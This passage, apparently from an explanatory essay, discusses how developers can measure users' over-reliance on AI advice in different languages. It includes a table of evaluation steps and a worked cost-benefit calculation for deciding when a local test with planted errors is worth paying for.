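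To measure over-reliance, the developer also has to know which advice was wrong. It could ask experts to check a random sample of answers in each language, then see what users did with the bad ones. This is fairly easy when a doctor clicks "accept" or "reject" in a program and a later test reveals the right diagnosis. It is harder for a chatbot, because the user usually closes the window afterward. The developer would have to ask some users, with their permission, what they did next.

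Developers can also state the limits of their evidence, for example by writing, "We tested this warning on 400 English-speaking adults in the United States, and have not tested it in Hindi." Such a statement is easy to write and more useful to a hospital in Delhi than a claim that the warning "helps users," because the hospital can see from it that it would have to test the warning in Hindi itself.

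| Step | What it would reveal | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Publish accuracy by language | How many errors users could accept | How many they do accept |
| Run a local test with planted errors | How often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice | Whether they behave the same way outside a test |
| Monitor acceptance of wrong advice | Which errors get through in real use | What would have happened with another design |
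| State limits on generality | Where the existing evidence stops | What happens beyond that point |

### When a local test is worth its cost

A test is worth paying for if it could change a decision that matters. Its value is roughly:

value = number of questions × errors prevented per question × harm per error × chance that the test leads to a better design

Suppose a test in language B would cost $30,000, including translation and staff. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its warning doesn't work in that language. If it doesn't, the test would reveal the problem, and a rewritten warning would prevent 3 accepted errors per 100 questions. For simplicity, suppose that rewriting the warning costs nothing and has no other effects.

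| Average harm from an accepted error | Questions needed for the test to pay for itself |
|---|---|
| $1, such as a few wasted minutes | 5,000,000 |
| $10, such as an unnecessary bus trip | 500,000 |
| $1,000, such as a serious delay in treatment | 5,000 |

A test would therefore be a poor use of money for a chatbot that suggests films to a few people, but a very good use of it for a medical assistant in a few busy clinics. In language A, where the same rewrite would prevent only 1 error per 100 questions, the developer would need three times as many questions to justify the test. This is another reason to measure accuracy in each language first.

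If a developer measures harm in money and values a lost day of work at local wages, a mistake that wastes someone's day will count for much less in Malawi than in Sweden. Tests would then seem least worthwhile in poor countries, where people may have the fewest ways to check an AI's advice. The developer can avoid this by counting days lost or illnesses made worse, and valuing them equally everywhere.

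When a language has few speakers, a single company may never get enough questions in it to justify paying for a test, even if the AI makes many mistakes in that language. Several companies could share the cost, or a health ministry could run one test and require every supplier to take part.

Some problems are so common that a developer can find them by testing with a few users. The jaundice app's explanations confused all 35 health workers, so asking five of them what the colours meant would almost certainly have revealed the problem in an afternoon.
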